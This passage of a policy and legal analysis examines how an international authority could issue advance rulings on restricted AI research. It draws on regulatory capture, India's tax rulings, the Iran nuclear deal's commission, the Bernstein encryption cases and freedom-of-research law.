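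Stronger evidence of influence would be the same project getting a different answer under a different name, or reviewers going easy on their future employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found such leniency among American patent examiners, who also judge technical ideas from written applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient toward other likely employers. The resulting patents were of lower quality.

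### Experts, colleagues and promoters

Companies have the most influence where they supply both the facts and the people who can check them. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work because they know the aircraft best. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency and that conflicts of interest had weakened the arrangement.

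An AI authority could limit company researchers to factual questions and still depend on them for its rulings. If a seconded researcher tells the authority that optimisers of a certain type lose their advantage in large models, that answer practically decides the imaging group's case. The authority would do better to ask researchers from two competing companies separately and keep their answers on file.

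Institutions that review their own staff have a motive to approve the work, because they want the grant and have to keep working with the applicant. Biosafety committees have this conflict, and hiring an outside board doesn't necessarily remove it. In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office made up a medical device and sent a plan for testing it on people to three commercial ethics boards. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. Applicants choose and pay these boards, so a board that refuses too often can lose business to a more lenient one.

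Some agencies have to promote an industry as well as restrain it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. A parliamentary commission on the 2011 Fukushima accident concluded that the industry had captured the regulators, and Japan replaced the agency in 2012.

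Under Article IX of the draft agreement, each state "creates or empowers" a domestic agency to explain the research categories and punish violations. A government could therefore give the job to the ministry responsible for growing its AI industry. A separate agency would be safer, though it would have less reason to care about the good research it stopped.

### When refusal is the safe answer

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. Committees had often investigated approvals. Patients harmed by a bad drug can testify, but patients who die for lack of a better one usually don't know that it would have saved them.

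The effect on an AI reviewer is easy to calculate. Suppose a wrongful approval would hurt the reviewer's career 20 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If *p* is the chance that a project is restricted, the reviewer does better to refuse whenever:

20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the public considers a wrongful approval only four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold should be 1/5, or 20%. The reviewer would therefore refuse the earlier hypothetical project, which had a 15% chance of being unlawful, although the public would want it approved. In the example with 1,000 requests, 5% were for restricted projects. That is already above 4.8%, so this reviewer would refuse a request before reading it.

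Someone who expects a single mistake to cause a catastrophe might put the public's ratio at 100 to one, which gives a threshold of about 1%. By that standard, the same reviewer is too lenient. The authority should choose and publish a ratio so that reviewers' fears for their careers don't determine it.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to work out such ratios for drugs in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% risk of approving a useless treatment. Weighing the harm from both kinds of error, the three calculated that the best figure was above 20% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and below 2% for prostate cancer. The usual limit was far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer, so a bias toward refusal can't be assumed everywhere.

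Reviewers can be over-cautious without anyone steering them. Over-caution becomes capture when somebody with a stake exploits it, for example a company that sends the board alarming letters about a competitor's project. The remedy is much the same in both cases, because the authority has to make wrongful refusals visible. One way to do this is to use the draft's whitelist of training techniques. Whenever the technical body adds a technique, it could check whether reviewers had earlier refused research on it, and ask them why.

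### India's tax rulings

India has tried both independent and in-house ruling bodies. It has one system for income tax and another for the goods and services tax (GST).

The income-tax authority dates from 1993. TaxGuru's *Budget 2021* describes three benches, each led by a chairman or vice-chairman who had to be a retired senior judge, with members from the revenue service and the law. For GST, the government set up an authority in every state, staffed by one central and one state tax officer. Before the tax began, Business Standard reported that industry expected officials to rule faster but worried about their independence.

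| Body | Who decides | Effect of a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Income-tax authority, 1993 to 2021 | A retired judge, a revenue member and a law member | Binds the applicant and the tax department |
| State GST authorities, since 2017 | Two tax officers | Binds the applicant and the officer responsible |
| Income-tax board, since 2021 | Two senior tax officers | Binds neither side |

The GST procedure was popular at first. State authorities had issued more than 75 orders by May 2018, according to Vantage Asia's *Trends show need to adjust GST advance ruling scheme*. But after about 130 orders, Bhattacharjee and Sharma reported in *GST advance rulings* that most had favoured the tax authorities. They still recommended the procedure for tax positions that officials were almost certain to dispute anyway.

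This pattern is consistent with bias but doesn't prove it. Companies may ask for rulings mainly when they hope to stretch a rule, in which case even a panel of judges would refuse most of them. Bias would be more likely if courts had reviewed a sample of the rulings and kept reversing those that favoured the tax authority. The GST system made this hard to test, because its appeal bodies also consist of tax officers. *Advance Ruling Provisions Under GST* (Devan, 2022) describes a case in the Calcutta High Court that challenged the whole arrangement because it didn't include a judge.

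Applicants believed the rulings were biased, whether or not they were. In *Contrary advance rulings on GST leave industry perplexed* (Seth, 2021), tax advisers at KPMG, EY and a smaller firm all said the rulings favored the tax department, and the KPMG adviser said clients tended to avoid applying. The authorities issued 525 rulings in 2019 and 318 in 2020, a fall of 39%, though the pandemic could account for much of that. A ruling office that applicants distrust loses its purpose even if its decisions are fair.

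Separate state authorities also contradicted each other. Maharashtra and Kerala let car dealers reclaim the tax on demonstration vehicles, while Madhya Pradesh and Haryana did not, so a car company operating in 20 states didn't know what to do. Devan found that Karnataka's appeal body set a rate of 5% on contracts to build solar plants and Maharashtra's set 18%, a difference of 13 million rupees on a contract worth 100 million. The Hindu's *Current set up for Advance Ruling defeats its purpose* reported that such contradictions were confusing whole industries.

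Parliament responded in 2019 with a national appeal authority for conflicting rulings, but the government never set it up. Jaggi reports in *Conflicting Advance Rulings Under GST* that a 2026 law let an existing body hear these appeals instead, and that the government chose the main bench of the GST tribunal, effective 1 April. The section of the law that creates the appeals was apparently still not in force when Jaggi wrote. By then, companies had waited about seven years for a way to resolve conflicting rulings.

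Some state authorities hardly functioned. Seth found that, as of April 2021, the latest orders from Delhi and Telangana dated from 2018, although the law gives an authority 90 days to rule.

The independent income-tax authority was slow too. It had six months to answer, but India's Supreme Court noted in 2020 that its average response time had reached about four years. AIFTP's *Constitution of the Board for Advance Ruling*, an article from a federation of tax practitioners, quotes the government's explanation that a bench could not sit without its chairman or vice-chairman, and that those posts had stayed vacant for long periods because eligible judges were unavailable.

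The government's solution was to stop using judges. A Board for Advance Rulings replaced the authority on 1 September 2021, according to Taxmann's *CBDT notifies ‘Board for Advance Rulings’ effective from 01-09-2021* (2021). Under the law quoted in ICAI's *Board for Advance Rulings*, the central tax board nominates two members, who must hold at least the rank of chief commissioner. In exchange, rulings no longer bind either side, and both the taxpayer and the department can appeal to a High Court.

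This answers the complaint about delay, but not the complaint of bias that taxpayers had been making against GST panels of the same type. It also gives up the main benefit of an advance ruling, because the department can now appeal against an answer it dislikes. The Income Tax Department's *Procedure on receipt of application* shows that the Income-tax Act 2025 keeps the board, so the government evidently regards the arrangement as permanent.

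A government can disable an independent panel without corrupting it by leaving its seats empty. India's vacancies had the same effect on an applicant who waited four years, whether they were deliberate or careless. An AI authority that relies on independent members should keep a list of approved substitutes, and members whose terms have ended should stay until their successors arrive.

### The superpowers' veto

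The draft agreement makes it easy for two governments to steer rulings. Each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues do not limit this veto to general rules, so it seems to cover answers to individual researchers. The United States, for example, could veto a favourable ruling for a Chinese company just to slow the company down.

A government could also protect its own company by vetoing a refusal. The draft doesn't specify whether the project would then be prohibited, controlled or free to proceed. It also doesn't require reasons for a veto or set a deadline for one.

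The council can also influence the technical body in less visible ways. Its members fund the body's regular budget and decide how to share the cost. They also appoint the Director-General, who runs the body, to a four-year term that can be renewed once. The council's own initiatives require consensus, so one country probably could not dismiss a Director-General alone. But one country could block a second term, which gives a Director-General nearing the end of the first a reason not to displease the United States or China.

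Scher and colleagues defend the council as reflecting geopolitical realities, since no agreement would work without both countries. This is a good argument for some kind of veto, but a much narrower one might satisfy both governments. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose vetoes over the military use of AI research that could be appealed and would apply only when a case met thresholds set in advance. They concede that hostile actors might still capture the bodies holding the veto.

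The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how advance approval of research can work between adversaries. Its Joint Commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain and the European Union. Most decisions needed consensus. Iran could use computers to design new types of centrifuge, the machines that enrich uranium. But for ten years, it had to give the commission a full presentation and get its approval before testing a prototype.

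The deal also separated prohibited work from controlled work, much as the draft agreement does. Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosions on computers at all. It could develop certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras, but only if the commission approved them for a non-nuclear purpose and the work was open to monitoring.

Purchases of sensitive goods had a stricter timetable. The selling country sent a proposal to the UN Security Council, which passed it to a working group of the commission. If no member objected within 30 working days, the group recommended approval. If a member objected, two members could ask the full commission to decide within ten more working days. The Security Council then had five working days to reject a recommended sale. Countries had submitted roughly 40 proposals by the end of 2018, and most won approval.

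So rivals with strong reasons to obstruct each other still cleared individual requests, at least in small numbers. This may be partly because a sale went ahead unless someone objected. The small caseload limits the comparison, since the commission's working group received as many requests in about three years as the hypothetical AI authority would receive in four days.

The commission kept its decisions secret at first, so outsiders had no way to tell a sensible technical exception from a political favour. The deal limited the size of new hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) unless the commission approved larger ones. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that the commission had secretly let Iran keep using 19 oversized cells. American officials denied that anyone had loosened the deal. The International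 Atomic Energy Agency published the commission's decisions that December.

The arrangement failed because governments abandoned it. The United States left the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran dropped its limits on centrifuge research in September 2019. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used the deal's procedure to bring back UN sanctions, over objections from Iran, Russia and China. The purchasing channel ended when the sanctions returned.

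An AI agreement could adopt similar deadlines. A council member might have ten working days to veto a ruling and give written reasons, after which the ruling would stand. A veto should not make work done before it unlawful. The two governments could sensibly reserve vetoes for disputes over categories of research and leave ordinary cases, such as the imaging group's, to the reviewers. Every ruling would still depend on both countries staying in the agreement.

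### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required many of them to have pollution audits, and the factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. In the treatment group, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

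Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their plants also cut their pollution. Because the plants received all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment alone would have achieved.

An AI authority could copy most of this. It could charge a flat fee, as India's GST authorities do; the GST Council's *Advance Ruling Mechanism* gives the fee as 5,000 rupees, whatever the answer. But a flat fee does little to prevent bias when the decision-maker's employer profits from one answer, which was the complaint about the GST authorities. For the same reason, an AI authority should not keep the fines it imposes.

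Randomly assigning reviewers works less well in a small field. If only three reviewers understand chip design, a company has a one-in-three chance of guessing which one will get its file, and it can befriend all three. Repeated measurement is also harder, because a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions but can't measure the effect of an untried optimiser.

Cooling-off periods, which bar officials for a year or more from joining companies they judged, have weaker evidence behind them. The patent study shows that the problem exists but does not show that a waiting period solves it. Another study found the opposite pattern at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where many lawyers who later moved to private law firms seemed to have pursued cases harder before they left, perhaps to show off their skill. A long wait would also discourage people from becoming reviewers, because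 it would delay their return to a fast-moving field. The authority might ban reviewers only from joining companies whose requests they had handled, and have someone else recheck those files when a reviewer leaves.

Outside members help if they are actually independent. In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15 years of votes by members of the US drug regulator's advisory committees. Members with financial ties only to the company behind a drug voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several companies showed no such leaning. The authority should therefore worry most about an expert who has worked for the applicant but no other company. The effect of such ties on decisions may be small, since an earlier study of 221 committee meetings found that excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would not have changed any overall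 result.

Publishing the reasons for rulings makes steering easier to notice. Tax advisers could complain about India's contradictory rulings only because they could read them, though their complaints didn't get the contradictions resolved.

Auditors can test a ruling office by resubmitting old cases in disguise. In 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles that psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors and their prestigious institutions with invented ones, and sent each back to the same journal. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, mostly for serious faults in method. Itiel Dror and colleagues ran a similar test on five fingerprint examiners in 2006. Each examiner received a pair of prints they had matched years earlier, with a misleading hint that the prints came from different people. Only one examiner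 judged them a match again.

Both experiments were tiny, but they show that the method can expose unreliable decisions that ordinary supervision had missed. An AI authority could send reviewers the same past project twice, once under a famous company's name and once under an obscure university's. It should include refused projects as well as approved ones, to catch over-caution. It should also tell reviewers to apply the rules and knowledge from the time of the original decision, since otherwise a method that was remarkable two years ago would look routine.

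Auditors need more test files to detect a smaller bias. If the office clears 80% of projects under the company's name and 60% under the university's, about 160 disguised files, half under each type of name, would give auditors an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. That would add less than 5% to the caseload of an office that receives 3,500 requests a year. If the gap were only five percentage points, auditors would need about 2,200 files for the same chance, so a company could keep a modest advantage for years without anyone being able to prove it.

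## Appeals, courts and freedom of research

Disguised test files can show that a ruling office favours famous companies, but they don't help an applicant it has already refused. If the Research Controls division prohibited the imaging group's optimiser, the group would need a quick way to correct factual mistakes, a fresh decision by different reviewers, and a court that could overrule both the division and the reviewers.

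### Three chances to overturn a refusal

Reconsideration, in which the same staff review their own decision, takes the least time and effort of any appeal step. If they misread eight chips as 80, or overlooked a promise to train only image models, they could correct the error within about ten working days. They are less likely to abandon a judgement they have just defended, so a group that disputes the judgement itself should be able to skip this step.

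People who had no part in the refusal should handle the second step. For the imaging group, these might be another staff member and another specialist in optimisers, who would read the request before they read the first decision. They should be able to replace that decision with their own, because sending the file back would start the wait again.

The appeal against a commodity jurisdiction determination offers much less. Under the eCFR regulation, an exporter first asks the State Department's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls to reconsider, and receives a written answer within 30 days. The exporter can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs, who has no deadline under the rule. Both officials work for the department that made the determination. The Arms Export Control Act also bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as munitions,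 so an exporter generally needs a constitutional argument to get a hearing.

German exporters can go further and sue in an administrative court. They first object to BAFA, which decides on the objection itself. If BAFA doesn't answer and has no good reason for the delay, they can normally sue after three months.

Only refused applicants appeal, so appeals can add approvals but not refusals, and some of the added approvals will be mistaken. Suppose the authority refused every project flagged in the earlier example of 1,000 requests, and every refused applicant appealed to an equally accurate panel with independent errors. The panel would approve about 86 lawful projects but also eight restricted ones, the same result as requiring two flags before refusing a project. An authority that offers appeals should account for such mistaken approvals when it decides how strict the first review needs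 to be.

Withdrawing a favourable ruling requires more care than refusing one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of how the United States could restrict AI, explain that the constitutional right to a fair procedure depends on having a legitimate claim to what the government takes away. In a 1972 case, a professor whose one-year contract had expired had no such claim. Drivers did have a claim to their licences in a 1971 case, in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident without first considering whether they might be at fault.

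By that reasoning, the imaging group would have a stronger claim to a hearing once it held a twelve-month ruling than while it was waiting for one. In an emergency, officials could probably still act before a hearing, since courts have let them seize diseased food before hearing the owner.

### A graduate student asks the State Department

Daniel Bernstein's dealings with the State Department in the 1990s show how badly a request for a ruling can go. Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse. He thought this distinction was absurd because, as Snuffle showed, encryption could be built around a hash function. The program was less than four printed pages long and left out the hash function, so it could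 not encrypt anything by itself.

*Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996), the second of three rulings by the federal judge who heard the case, sets out the correspondence between Bernstein and the State Department. On 30 June 1992 Bernstein asked for a commodity jurisdiction determination on three items, which were the encrypting program, the decrypting program and an academic paper about the method. The department replied on 20 August that "Snuffle 5.0" was a munition and needed a licence before export. The reply did not make clear whether "Snuffle 5.0" included the paper.

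Bernstein wrote again in March and April 1993, describing some information hypothetically. The State Department (1993) answered on 27 May that it could not advise on hypothetical descriptions and that he should submit the actual technical data. That policy would not help AI researchers who want an answer before they start, because they would have only a description to submit.

On 15 July Bernstein filed a second request, which listed five items separately so that the State Department would have to rule on each one. On 22 September, while he waited, he appealed the first determination to an official in the same department, writing in *Commodity Jurisdiction appeal for snuffle 5.0 software* (1993) that the designation might have no factual basis. On 5 October the department ruled that all five items were munitions, including the paper and some instructions in plain English.

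Bernstein sued in 1995. That June, the State Department wrote that its rulings had covered only the two programs. It classed the English instructions as controlled technical data but said the paper did not appear to meet even that definition. Patel told the government to decide, and on 25 July 1996 the department confirmed that its rules did not cover the paper, more than four years after Bernstein had asked about it. Officials had taken 51 days to answer his first request and 82 to answer his second, but neither answer settled which of his documents he could publish.

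Another applicant, Philip Karn, got a clearer answer. In March 1994 he asked the State Department about a diskette containing source code from the book *Applied Cryptography*, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The department ruled that the diskette was a munition, although anyone could export the printed book and type the code in.

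### Four decisions and no binding precedent

The government argued that the courts could not review what belonged on the munitions list. Judge Patel let the case proceed on 15 April 1996 because Bernstein had a constitutional claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she held for the first time in this ruling that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment.

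On 9 December she ruled that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. A prior restraint stops people before they speak or publish, whereas an ordinary criminal law punishes them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because nobody can judge the harm or value of something that never appeared.

President Clinton had moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department three weeks before that ruling, so Bernstein had to challenge a second set of rules. In August 1997 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997), with Patel again presiding, struck those down too. She rejected both the argument that encryption was free from all regulation because code is speech and the government's attempt to treat what code does as unrelated to what it expresses.

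In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999) rejected the government's appeal by two votes to one. The government argued that it was regulating what encryption code does, regardless of any ideas the code might express. The majority replied that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines, and use it to express ideas much as economists use graphs. It added that if a little functionality removed all protection, people would lose their freedom of speech as soon as computers could obey spoken commands. Nelson's dissent accepted that source code can be expressive but treated exporting it as conduct that usually isn't.

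On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the decision, the chief judge withdrew the opinion because most of the court's eligible judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). A withdrawn opinion is not binding, though later judges can still find its reasoning persuasive. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the larger panel never ruled on the merits, and Patel dismissed the case in 2003.

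Mark and Scher instead attribute the lack of precedent to the government withdrawing the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. The appeal judges, Fletcher and colleagues, expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version of a program, because Snuffle did not involve any. Mark and Scher mistakenly write that the judges refused to protect it. The mistake matters because they compare a model's weights to object code when they argue that weights are probably not protected speech. Their other reason, that engineers don't use billions of individual numbers to explain ideas to each other, is stronger.

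The federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. An American researcher challenging a refusal today could therefore expect a court to take the claim seriously, but could not know who would win.

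### Testing an AI procedure against *Freedman*

The rules for lawful licensing of speech come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the procedure could delay a film for too long without a judge's involvement.

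The court required three safeguards. A censor may hold up speech only for a short, fixed period. A court must review the decision promptly. And the censor must go to court to keep the speech suppressed and prove its case there. Fletcher and colleagues found that Commerce's encryption rules failed the first two, so they did not need to consider the third.

The arrangements suggested so far for the imaging group would also fail.

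| Safeguard | Commerce's encryption rules, 1999 | AI procedure suggested so far | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed period | 90 days, but no limit once an application went to the President | 30 days for a first answer, but no end date for the hold on publishing | The hold ends after 30 days unless a court extends it |
| Prompt court review | None | None yet | A judge decides within a further 30 days |
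| Censor goes to court and proves the case | Judges did not decide | The group would have to sue | The authority applies to the court and carries the burden of proof |

The fourth limit in the sample conditional ruling causes the most trouble. It forbids the group to release its code until the division has replied to the final report, and sets no deadline for the reply. A slow official could suppress the paper for years without refusing it. The default for low-risk requests has the same flaw, since the experiments may start after 30 days but the group must keep the method secret until somebody answers.

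The Executive Council's veto could recreate the gap in time limits that defeated Commerce's rules. Under those rules, officials met their 90-day limit if they referred an application to the President, who had no time limit. Giving the Council ten working days to veto would close that gap only if the time limit on the publishing hold kept running during those days.

Judges disagree about the third safeguard. In a 1990 case about licences for sex shops, three justices thought that the government need not go to court when the applicant has a business at stake and will probably sue anyway. That may be true of an AI company, but a doctoral student with one disputed paper is more likely to change topic than to sue. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city need not follow *Freedman* when it issues permits for events in a park without regard to what people will say there. A rule that picks out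 papers on training efficiency would probably not qualify for that exception.

A rule without clear limits would fail even if its procedures were prompt. Commerce could refuse any licence that was inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, which the appeal judges considered hardly any limit. Where officials have that much discretion over speech, a person may challenge the whole system without first applying to it. The draft agreement's definitions are narrower, but its technical body may change them. Someone could therefore sue an American ruling office before it receives any requests.

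Putting the rules in a treaty would not avoid these problems, because the Supreme Court has held since 1957 that an international agreement does not override constitutional rights. Having the domestic agency formally adopt each ruling would also help, since international organisations often have immunity from lawsuits.

### Secret research and approved models

Mark and Scher distinguish between two policies that could slow AI. One would classify research, making it a crime to publish, and the other would require government approval before a company releases a model.

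They expect courts to treat classification as a classic prior restraint, an outright ban on publication. National security alone does not justify one. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that it had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. The government could not show this, and the newspapers published the history.

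The government has met that test in court once on a comparable subject. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher point out that the government could prove what a hydrogen bomb does, but as of September 2025 nobody had seen AI cause comparable destruction. They find no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

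The government would find this test hard to meet for the imaging group's paper. Even if a judge accepted that superintelligence could kill everyone, it would be hard to call the optimiser's contribution to that damage direct or immediate. The optimiser would contribute only if somebody adapted it to language models, it kept its advantage at scale, and a developer with enough chips used it in a dangerous training run. The government might do better with a paper that removed the last known obstacle to building superintelligence, but most borderline requests would be more like the imaging group's.

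Mark and Scher are more optimistic about the legality of requiring approval for model releases. They call it an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. If judges consider the safety tests neutral about what a model says, the government needs only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it.

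If judges decide that the tests do regulate content, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The government can meet that standard. In 2010, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think help with biological weapons would fit that precedent better than loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

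This difference is awkward for a ruling office because a law covering finished models and their weights would be the easiest to defend, but the office would mostly rule on algorithms, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects. They recommend that governments avoid blanket bans on research and classify only what meets the strict test. Article VIII of the draft agreement would restrict much more than they recommend.

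### What the Atomic Energy Act offers as a model

The United States has kept one field of science secret by law since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material, and on using that material to generate energy. Information that fits this definition is "born secret", meaning that it is classified even if no official has marked it, and it stays classified until the government declassifies it. Mark and Scher stress that the rule covers work by private and academic researchers.

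Congress loosened the system in 1954 by letting industry use some of the secret research. Officials could declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk". AI research would need a similar but faster way to lift restrictions.

Mark and Scher treat the Act mainly as evidence that Congress can give an agency this kind of power. No agency has it for AI, and the Supreme Court now expects explicit authority from Congress on questions of great economic importance. They also want Congress to exempt the agency from several slow procedures. One of these applies whenever the government asks ten or more people the same questions, so it would probably cover the form for requesting a ruling. They say the process takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Without an exemption, adding a question to the form, such as one about 8-bit arithmetic, could take most of a year.

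The Act is weaker evidence that courts would accept such secrecy for AI. *The Progressive* remains the only case in which a judge directly addressed born secrets, and prosecutors have usually preferred to use the Espionage Act. Bomb makers also need materials that governments can guard, while someone who reads about a better optimiser may be able to use it on chips they already own.

A born-secret rule could also make it illegal to prepare a request for a ruling. If the imaging group's method were already secret by definition, the group might break the law by describing it to a university lawyer. The law would have to protect good-faith requests and the conversations needed to write them.

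### Publishing, experimenting and taking public money

A ruling of "prohibited" under the draft agreement would stop the group from publishing, from running its experiments and from using a grant for either. American law treats these three restrictions very differently.

Publication has the strongest protection, as Bernstein's case and the Pentagon Papers show. The law on experiments is much less settled. Bernstein won the right to share code, but the judges were not asked to decide whether he had a right to run it. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to do research, and governments routinely regulate dangerous experiments. The legal scholar John Robertson argued in 1977 that the First Amendment should protect research as a necessary step toward publishing, while letting the government regulate harmful methods.

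A limit on chips or operations is probably the easiest research rule to defend, because it applies whatever the researcher hopes to learn. Courts generally accept a law that burdens speech only incidentally if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Article VIII would be harder to defend on that ground. It would forbid an experiment on eight chips because of what it might reveal, and a judge could see this as an indirect way to suppress ideas.

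The government has the most freedom when it restricts research through funding, since it need not pay for work it dislikes, but there are limits on the conditions it can attach. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford University, which had refused a contract clause that let officials block the publication of preliminary results from artificial-heart research. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups fighting AIDS adopt its views on prostitution as a condition of a grant. A rule that federal money may not pay for work on general-purpose optimisers would probably survive a court challenge. If it also barred grant holders from doing such work with private money, it would be much more likely to be struck down.

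### Hamburger's objection to review boards

American universities generally require an institutional review board to approve research on people before it begins, largely because federal rules mandate this for funded studies. A historian or sociologist may need permission just to ask people questions. In *The New Censorship* (2004) and later work, Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that these boards license speech, much as English officials once licensed printing presses.

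Hamburger's strongest argument is about the definition of research, which depends on whether someone aims to produce generalisable knowledge. A person can ask a neighbour about a divorce out of curiosity, but may need approval to ask the same question for a study. The danger to the neighbour is the same, so in Hamburger's view the rules single out the pursuit of knowledge. He also rejects the defence that universities run the boards and merely accept conditions on their grants, because the government would then be using private institutions to do what it may not do itself.

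Defenders of the boards, including the law professor James Weinstein, reply that most of what they review is conduct, such as giving someone an experimental drug. The people in a study can suffer harm and often can't judge the risk themselves. The government also has more freedom to set conditions on research it pays for. Hamburger's case is strongest for interviews and surveys, where the government has partly conceded it. Rules that took general effect in 2019 exclude oral history and journalism, and exempt many surveys from full review. No court has struck down the system as a whole.

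The replies defend an AI board less well. The imaging group's experiment uses existing scans, so it touches no patient, and the computers can't hurt anyone in the room. The board would review the work because of what people might learn from it, which is what Hamburger objects to. This criticism applies less to biosafety committees because they also keep dangerous organisms inside a laboratory.

An AI board could answer that running chips is also conduct, and that some knowledge is dangerous in itself. The first argument supports a limit on computing better than it supports a ban on a topic. Courts would judge the second by the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

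### Freedom of research in Europe

European constitutions mention research explicitly. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom must be respected. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it would cover a European regulation implementing the draft agreement. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University's main operations out of Budapest.

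Article 52 allows restrictions on this right only if they have a basis in law, leave its essence intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Article 47 guarantees access to an independent tribunal, so an internal appeal like the State Department's would not be enough for a European authority.

Germany's Basic Law gives research stronger protection on paper. Article 5(3) declares research and teaching free and, unlike the article's protection of ordinary opinion, has no clause allowing general laws to limit that freedom. The Federal Constitutional Court lets the state restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life. The freedom covers choosing a question, carrying out the work and publishing the result, so a German researcher would not have to argue that an experiment is a kind of speech.

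German judges may nevertheless be more willing than American ones to accept precautions against uncertain harm. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of fields, against a challenge based partly on freedom of research. It reasoned that legislators had a special duty of care because scientists had not yet settled the long-term effects. A government defending limits on AI research could make the same argument without having to prove immediate and irreparable damage.

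The authority would still have to show that no milder measure would work. If limits on the models, computing power and code release dealt with the danger of the imaging group's optimiser, a German court could overturn a complete ban and leave the authority to issue a conditional ruling.

China's constitution also promises freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. If regulators refused to approve a project, the refusal could therefore take effect at once in China but spend years in litigation in the United States. If a US judge then let the project go ahead, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the court had acted independently or the US government was cheating.

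## Publishing rulings and building precedent

Chinese officials could judge an American court's decision more easily if they could compare it with published rulings on similar projects. Some researchers would also find their question already answered and would not need to file a request. But a published ruling reveals part of what the applicant was planning, and loose wording can lead later reviewers to clear work that nobody meant to allow.

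A ruling can affect the applicant, other people with similar projects, and the authority's own later decisions, and the authority can set each effect separately. It could protect the imaging group fully and warn everyone else not to rely on the group's ruling, but the ruling becomes a precedent only if the authority also requires its reviewers to explain any departure from it.

### What a customs ruling does for the next importer

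On request, US Customs and Border Protection rules on the tariff treatment of goods before they arrive. Under the governing regulation, eCFR's *Administrative Rulings*, a ruling letter binds all agency staff until the agency modifies or revokes it. Officers at the port still check that the goods match the letter's description.

Other importers get much less protection. The regulation advises them not to rely on somebody else's letter, because the agency can often change it without notifying them. They may still cite the principle behind the letter as authority in a case with the same circumstances, at their own risk, and they can write to the agency to ask whether the ruling still stands.

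Applicants must disclose any earlier or pending customs decision they know of on the same transaction. If two ports treat similar goods differently, an affected importer can petition headquarters, which takes public comments for 15 days and then has 15 days to answer. Indian companies with contradictory tax rulings waited about seven years for a comparable remedy.

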